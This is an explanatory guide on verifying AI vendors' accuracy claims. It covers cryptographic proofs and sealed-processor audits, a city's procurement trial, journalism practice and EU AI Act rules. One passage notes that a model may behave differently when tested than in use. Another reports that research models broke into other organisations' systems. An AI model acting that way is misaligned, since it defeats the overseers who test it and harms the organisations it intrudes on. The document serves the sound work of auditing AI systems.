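If half the calculations are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest vendor could keep making new proofs until the samples missed every error, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Even with that many attempts, the chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion.

The default settings assume that at least half of a cheating vendor's calculations are wrong, so the system doesn't guarantee to catch a vendor that skips just under half of the work or replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering that threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much checking. Song argues that realistic cheating is easier to detect, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every calculation wrong. That should reassure a customer who suspects the vendor of cutting costs, but it is much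 less reassuring for a test score, because a vendor can turn a wrong answer into a right one by changing a single token. If the proof checked 105 tokens of a 1,000-token reply, it would miss that change about 90% of the time.

FlashProve-Next is also slow. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating the reply. Honest vendors can also fail the check if they use the wrong settings. With a common default in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI models, most of the results Song checked in two kinds of layer fell outside the permitted error. Correcting this slowed the model by less than 3%.

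### Running the test inside a sealed processor

Special hardware avoids most of this overhead. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that can certify which code it ran without revealing the data. The chip encrypts everything in the sealed area so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate.

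Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models in a TEE.

1. Loading: the TEE starts up and attests to its software. The vendor and the tester each check the attestation, then send in the model and the questions in encrypted form.
2. Running: the TEE runs the tester's code on the model, in a compartment that stops either side's code from interfering with the result. Only the overall score comes out.
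3. Attestation: the TEE signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
4. Registry: the statement goes into a public log, where customers and regulators can look it up.
5. Use: a customer sends a request to a TEE that loads the vendor's model and stops if its hash doesn't match the log. The reply comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score.

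Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype with Amazon's TEEs and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The TEEs had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU. A vendor selling the full model would therefore have received a certificate for the compressed one.

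The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens per second against 202 on the GPU. At the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor with no TEE. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, since the TEE itself only about doubled the cost. Some newer GPUs can work with TEEs, and Schnabl and colleagues expected these to bring the total down to as little as five times the GPU's cost.

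### Secret questions for a secret model

*TRUCE* (2024) was an early proposal to run private benchmarks on private models inside a TEE. That year, AISI tried the idea with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that AISI supplied biology questions, Anthropic supplied the model, and the test took less than two hours once both were in the TEE. But this was only a rehearsal. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the test used five rows of data, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

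Trask and colleagues then ran a more realistic pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with private prompts designed to get harmful answers in a Singaporean context. In a separate test, the research institute AVERI used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Each side could inspect most of the other's code, and nothing ran until both had approved it.

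The testers still had to trust Google more than a TEE is meant to require. A TEE protects its contents unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break in. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and its own service checked the attestations. Some of the code that ran the model also stayed hidden, because rewriting it with openly available parts would have been too much work. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. The arrangement was still safer than sending the prompts through Google's ordinary service, where they could end up in training data through a forgotten log.

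Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and the paper gives no score for Gemini. The pilot is therefore evidence that the method can work on a commercial model, but not evidence of how safe that model is. The model was also small by current standards and ran on a single GPU. The largest models are spread over many chips, which makes them harder to run entirely inside a TEE. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest running such a model normally, recording hashes along the way, and then repeating randomly chosen parts of the work in a TEE.

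### Choosing between the two methods

| | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 70 to 100 times the normal amount in the 2026 systems that hide the weights | Under 5% with a suitable GPU, according to its manufacturer |
| Can the model stay secret from the tester? | Yes, apart from its general design in some systems | Yes |
| Can the questions stay secret from the vendor? | No | Yes |
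| Whom readers must trust | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and whoever checked the software in the TEE |
| Readiness in late 2026 | Prototypes, tested on models with public weights | Chips on sale, and a pilot with a commercial model |

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the better choice for most tests today, because it adds little computation and can keep both the model and the test questions secret. Its main weakness is the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack TEEs, and one compromised chip could expose both the model and the questions. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score more credible, but a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the model or the questions.

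A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer's honesty, which matters when a regulator and a vendor have no hardware they both trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such proofs suit occasional audits on request, and that TEEs or random checks can be enough elsewhere. But a program can still implement a sound method incorrectly. FlashProve's developers showed that their method is sound using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

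Hospitals cannot order either method as a routine service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and 15 were already supported by commercial technology. But those readiness ratings assumed that the operator would cooperate, and a vendor that exaggerates its scores may not. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than computing does.

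### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof confirms that a test result was calculated correctly, but a correct result can still support a misleading claim. Workado could have proved that its detector scored 98.3% on academic abstracts, but that would not have shown how well it worked on the marketing copy its customers were checking. A proof also doesn't show that the answer key is right. When people have to judge the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot and clinicians would when scoring hospital summaries, readers still depend on their judgement.

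A vendor could also commit to 27 versions of a model, test them all and publish a valid proof for only the best one. A public log of tests helps only if the vendor has to register each test before it knows the result and can't run the same test elsewhere. Fresh questions that the vendor sees only once protect buyers better.

A proof of a test score does not show which model customers get afterwards. Each reply needs its own proof or attestation, as in the last step of Attestable Audits. South and colleagues suggest a method that needs fewer proofs, in which customers challenge the vendor to prove a few replies after receiving them. If the vendor used a cheaper model for 10% of replies, customers who challenged 50 replies at random would catch it 99.5% of the time. The vendor must not know in advance which replies customers will challenge.

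A model may behave differently outside the test even if it is the same model that was tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently on the road. A proof would have confirmed that the cars were running that software, but it would not have revealed the cheating.

### Outputs that anyone can check

Sometimes a buyer can ignore the model and check its work. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities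 certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

To accept the proof, readers need only trust the checking software and confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. They don't need to trust Anthropic, see Claude's weights or know its error rate. Undisclosed failed attempts don't matter either, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first.

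Failed attempts matter to someone who wants to know how often Claude succeeds. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's first attempt to have Claude translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form failed. Anthropic later succeeded with several dozen AI agents, which produced 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The finished translation can be checked line by line, but a buyer can't tell from it how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

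Some everyday products also produce work that is easy to check. A hospital can use a secret model to plan nurses' shifts and confirm in seconds that no nurse has two shifts at once. If the plan fails that check, the hospital can reject it, whatever accuracy the vendor advertised.

Most reliability claims concern work that is harder to check. No program can decide whether a summary leaves out something that a particular patient's doctor needed to know, so an expert has to compare the summary with the chart. The vendor could link each sentence of the summary to the line of the chart that supports it. This would make false statements quicker to spot, but the doctor would still have to read the chart to find an allergy that the summary left out.

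## Working out the discount for a purchase, a news story or an investigation

Few products do work that a computer can check, so buyers, reporters and regulators still have to decide how much to trust a vendor's figure. They can all follow the same five steps, although a reporter on deadline will rarely have time for the last one.

1. Restate the claim so that somebody could prove it wrong.
2. Find out how often similar products have performed as well as the decision requires.
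3. Allow for the vendor choosing its best result, or testing the product on easier work than it will do in practice.
4. Ask what the vendor will lose if the claim is false.
5. Test the product if the result could change the decision and the test costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent.

Mossel (2026) argues that reports of language models reaching human-level general intelligence aren't rigorous scientific claims, because nobody could disprove them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues) describes a related problem, in which companies test a model on a narrow task, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim that it can reason. Somebody can check the narrower claim that the model answers 85% of those questions correctly.

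### A city buys a document tool

Suppose a city wants software that copies details from permit applications into its records. Under an NDA, the vendor shows the city a report in which the tool made mistakes in 1% of documents. The city expects to process 400,000 documents over a four-year contract. After the price of the software, the city would save $2 of staff time on each document, but each document with a mistake would cost $50 to fix. The purchase saves money only if the error rate is below 2/50, or 4%. Each percentage point above or below that changes the city's net savings over the contract by $200,000.

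The city first restates the claim as a prediction that at most 1% of the records for its own applications will have a wrong name, address, date or permit type when a clerk compares them with the originals.

The city then looks for users of similar tools. The vendor offers to introduce some customers but would naturally pick satisfied ones, so the city searches public contract records instead. Six of the ten tools it finds stayed below 4%, which suggests a 60% chance that this one will too. The reviews of medical AI would be a poor substitute because they cover no document tools.

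The vendor's report covers only typed forms, and 30% of the city's applications are handwritten. A tool could really have a 1% error rate on typed forms and still miss the city's threshold. The city guesses that a report like this one could accompany 90% of tools that would meet the threshold and 75% of tools that wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the chance that the tool meets the threshold only from 60% to 64%.

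Finally, the city asks the vendor to promise a refund of one year's fees if the error rate on the city's documents exceeds 4%. That is four times the rate in the report, so a confident vendor should accept easily, but this one refuses. If half of good vendors and 90% of bad ones would also refuse, the chance that this vendor is good falls to 50%.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the error rate is below 4% |
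|---|---|
| Six of ten similar tools stayed below 4% | 60% |
| The vendor's report gives 1%, on typed forms | 64% |
| The vendor refuses the refund | 50% |
| A trial finds 15 mistakes in 500 documents | 85% |
| A larger trial finds 60 in 2,000 | 99% |

The last two rows assume that, before the trial, the city considers every error rate from 0% to 8% equally likely. Then buying without a test would gain nothing on average. If the city could learn the true rate, it would buy half the time and gain an average of $400,000 when it did, so knowing the rate exactly would be worth $200,000 on average. Checking 500 documents at five minutes each would cost $2,000 in staff time at $48 an hour, so the city should clearly run the trial.

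### Is a larger trial worth the money?

The clerks find mistakes in 15 of the 500 documents, which is 3%. The 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, so the trial doesn't settle whether the true rate is below 4%. It nearly rules out the vendor's figure of 1% for the city's documents, because at that rate the clerks would find mistakes in 15 or more documents in only about one of every 5,000 trials this size. But the city doesn't need the vendor's figure to be right, since a tool with a 3% error rate would still save it $200,000.

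After the first trial, there is about a 15% chance that the true rate is above 4%. If so, the rate will average about 4.5%, and the city will lose about $100,000 by buying. The expected loss is therefore about $15,000, which is the most that further testing could be expected to save. Checking another 1,500 documents would cost $6,000.

The larger trial wouldn't prevent all of that loss, because even 2,000 documents can give a misleading result. Suppose the city won't buy if it finds 80 or more mistakes in total. Averaged over the results the extra documents could give, the larger trial would prevent a loss of about $10,000. The trial costs $6,000, so the gain is small, and a long delay could cancel it. For a town with a tenth as many documents, the larger trial would prevent a loss of only $1,000, so the town should buy after the first trial, even though the interval includes 4%.

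In the second round, the city finds 45 more mistakes, making 60 in 2,000. The interval is now about 2.3% to 3.8%, which is entirely below 4%. The city should choose the final number of documents before it starts this round. If it kept adding documents until the interval fell below 4%, it would be more likely to get that result by chance.

A breakdown by type of document is even more useful than the total. Suppose the clerks found 14 mistakes in 1,400 typed forms and 46 in 600 handwritten ones. The vendor's 1% was right for typed forms, but the rate for handwriting was 7.7%, far above the city's limit. If the vendor charges by the document and clerks keep processing the handwritten applications, the city will save about $420,000 instead of $200,000. The city might have noticed the difference in error rates after the first 500 documents, so it should record each document's type from the start.

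Once the city has the results, it can add to the contract a limit for each type and the right to repeat the acceptance test after an update.

### What journalists can ask

Reporters usually have less access than the city and much less time. An LSE guide (2021) suggests that they consider testing systems themselves. This is practical for a public chatbot, but seldom for software that only hospitals or governments can buy. For most stories, reporters have to rely on asking questions.

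Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* says that reporters who hear a figure like "95 percent accuracy" should ask whether it was measured on a held-back part of the original data or on realistic examples. They should also ask whether the company chose the right measure, and whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, shows why the choice of measure matters. The algorithm was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it produced twice as many false alarms for Black defendants.

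Outside experts can sometimes judge a claim without seeing the evidence. The same guide describes the Dallas Morning News's reporting on Social Sentinel, a company that said it could identify students at risk of harming themselves or others from their social media posts. Experts told the newspaper that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post, which made the company's claim implausible. An expert on the task is often more useful for judging plausibility than an expert on AI. The Open Notebook (2023), a publication for science journalists, recommends asking AI researchers who weren't involved in the work whether a result is new.

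Reporters can't make those calls under some embargoes. An ordinary embargo gives journalists early access if they wait until an agreed time to publish. SEJ's *"Close-Hold Embargos" Control Journalists at FDA, Other Agencies* (2016) notes that this gives them time to study a complex story. A close-hold embargo also forbids them to consult outsiders before then, so the first stories contain only the source's account. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used such embargoes for some announcements. Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* reports that the public learned of one only because a New York Times editor had added a sentence mentioning it.

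The Association of Health Care Journalists responded by advising its members to be wary of these agreements and to tell their audience when they accept one. Freyer reports in *AHCJ adds to its ethical framework for journalists' decisions* that the FDA later banned the practice. The advice applies equally well to AI launches. Before accepting an embargo, a reporter should ask to show the figures to at least one outside expert who will also keep them secret. If the company refuses, the reporter can publish a better story a day later.

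A reporter working under any embargo should ask how many cases were tested, what counted as an error, which version was tested, how many versions or settings were tried, and who ran and paid for the test. The figures are also worth rechecking at publication, since OpenAI's score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 changed between the embargoed draft and the live post.

### How to report a figure nobody has checked

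Adding "the company says" tells readers where a number came from, but not whether to believe it. The Associated Press's guidance tells journalists not to quote company representatives about the power of their technology without providing a check on what they say, according to Meir's summary in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. If no check exists, the reporter should say so beside the figure. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) criticises a Bloomberg story that reported 90% accuracy for a crime-prediction algorithm without any details that would help readers understand the number.

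Evaluation Cards, the project that collects published AI test results, has a guide that advises reporters to separate a developer's own results from other people's, date each one, and avoid treating a missing result as a failure. A reporter can confirm that "the company has published no safety test", but writing "the product failed to show it was safe" suggests that somebody tested it.

Here is how a reporter might rewrite a story about an invented company, Tallowby.

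| | First version | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Tallowby's AI reads city forms with 99% accuracy | Tallowby launches AI form reader but won't release test results |
| Sentence | The breakthrough tool makes mistakes in only 1% of documents, freeing clerks from hours of checking. | Tallowby says the tool makes mistakes in 1% of documents, based on its own test of typed forms. It declined to release the test, and no outside results are available. |

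The headline leaves out the figure because it has no room for the conditions attached to it. "Won't release" is fair only if the reporter asked and the company refused. "Breakthrough" is the company's word. The story also omits the promise about clerks' time because nobody measured it.

Sometimes a reporter should leave the accuracy figure out of a story. A reporter who can't find out what the company counted can't explain the figure, and most readers will remember "99%" better than any warning attached to it. A story about a new office or a funding round doesn't need the figure. But if a city council spent public money because of an unchecked figure, the story should include it to explain the decision.

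Reporters can also return to a story later. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, said in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that AI coverage lacks follow-up on whether products worked. A customer who has used the tool for six months may be able to give a reporter the error rate that the company wouldn't.

### What European regulators can see

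Regulators can often demand the evidence instead of guessing at it. The FTC does this through private requests, and the European Union's AI Act gives European authorities specific powers over systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI for some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A tool that only copies details from permit forms may well fall outside this category.

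Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). A recital explaining the law's purpose adds that this information should be clear and free of misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The buyer will receive this declaration with the instructions, though a reporter may not see it.

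The European Commission's *Article 74* describes how authorities can check such a declaration. Companies must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. That should let an authority see whether a declared 1% came only from typed forms. To get the source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

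Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, so a company can't easily argue that showing its test data to a regulator would reveal it to competitors. But buyers and reporters may learn nothing until the authority acts.

Most of this won't help anyone check an accuracy figure before December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

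| Part of the AI Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality of information given to authorities (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 |
| Most general rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force | 2 August 2026 |
| Declared accuracy for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Declared accuracy for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Spanish AI agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to the accuracy rule, but the guide isn't binding and lists the European accuracy standard as still under development. Companies may therefore have to declare accuracy before there is a common way to measure it. Two vendors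 could both declare 99% accuracy and mean different things, as makers of hospital summary software already can.

The July amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on such a model when the same company or group makes both. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. The office will learn much more by using these powers to get the test results than by working out how far to discount a press release.

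### Three people, three discounts

Suppose the city, a reporter and a regulator all think there is an 80% chance that a vendor's figure is roughly right. They can reasonably use that figure differently.

The city can act on 80% if it can limit its loss, for example with a trial, a refund or a right to cancel. It is also comparing the software with clerks, who make mistakes too. A city that demanded near-certainty would reject some good tools and miss the savings.

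A reporter who stated 20 such figures as facts would expect to be wrong about four of them. Readers can't get a refund, and some might buy a product or support a policy because of the story. The reporter loses little by attributing the figure or leaving it out, and so should be much stricter than the city about stating it as a fact.

For a regulator, a 20% chance that the figure is wrong may be enough to request the evidence, especially if the product affects patients or many people, but it is far too low to justify accusing the vendor of deception. A public accusation can destroy a small company, and a regulator that can see the test results has little excuse for accusing a vendor without checking them. If it does accuse a vendor, it should publish a measured error rate, which the Texas attorney general didn't do with Pieces.

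### Are unchecked claims worth nothing?

A simpler rule would be to ignore every claim that nobody has checked. Columbia Journalism Review gives similar advice, telling journalists not to believe companies' claims without real-world validation. The rule is quick to apply, and vendors can't get around it by repeating a claim. It is also nearly right for a flattering figure that the vendor could state without expense or risk. In the earlier example, such a claim raised the chance that a product was good from 30% to 31%.

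Ignoring every unchecked claim throws away useful information when a claim is unflattering. Suppose 20 vendors offer a city a document tool, and eight of them report error rates above 4% on forms like the city's. Those vendors have little reason to exaggerate their errors, so the city can drop all eight without testing them and save the $16,000 it would spend on trials.

Buyers have more reason to believe a company when it admits a serious failure. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. Holz still credits the companies for reporting it, and rightly, since a company is very unlikely to invent a break-in by its own model. In at least one case, outsiders also knew part of what happened. Tech Policy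 Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

A company's admission is good evidence that an incident happened, but much weaker evidence that there were no others. Anthropic's first search of its own records, for example, missed an incident. A company might also disclose a small problem to seem candid about larger ones. Customers should believe the admission and still ask how the company searched for other incidents.

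The rule can also discount flattering figures too heavily when similar claims have usually proved accurate. Developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond were close to Epoch AI's own scores, so a buyer who ignored a new score until someone repeated the test would usually be discarding a nearly correct number.

People also misapply the rule by treating an uninformative claim as if it were false. If the city ignored the vendor's 1% figure, it would go back to the record of similar tools, which gave a 60% chance of staying below 4%. It would have no reason to assume the tool was bad and would still have good reason to spend $2,000 on a trial.
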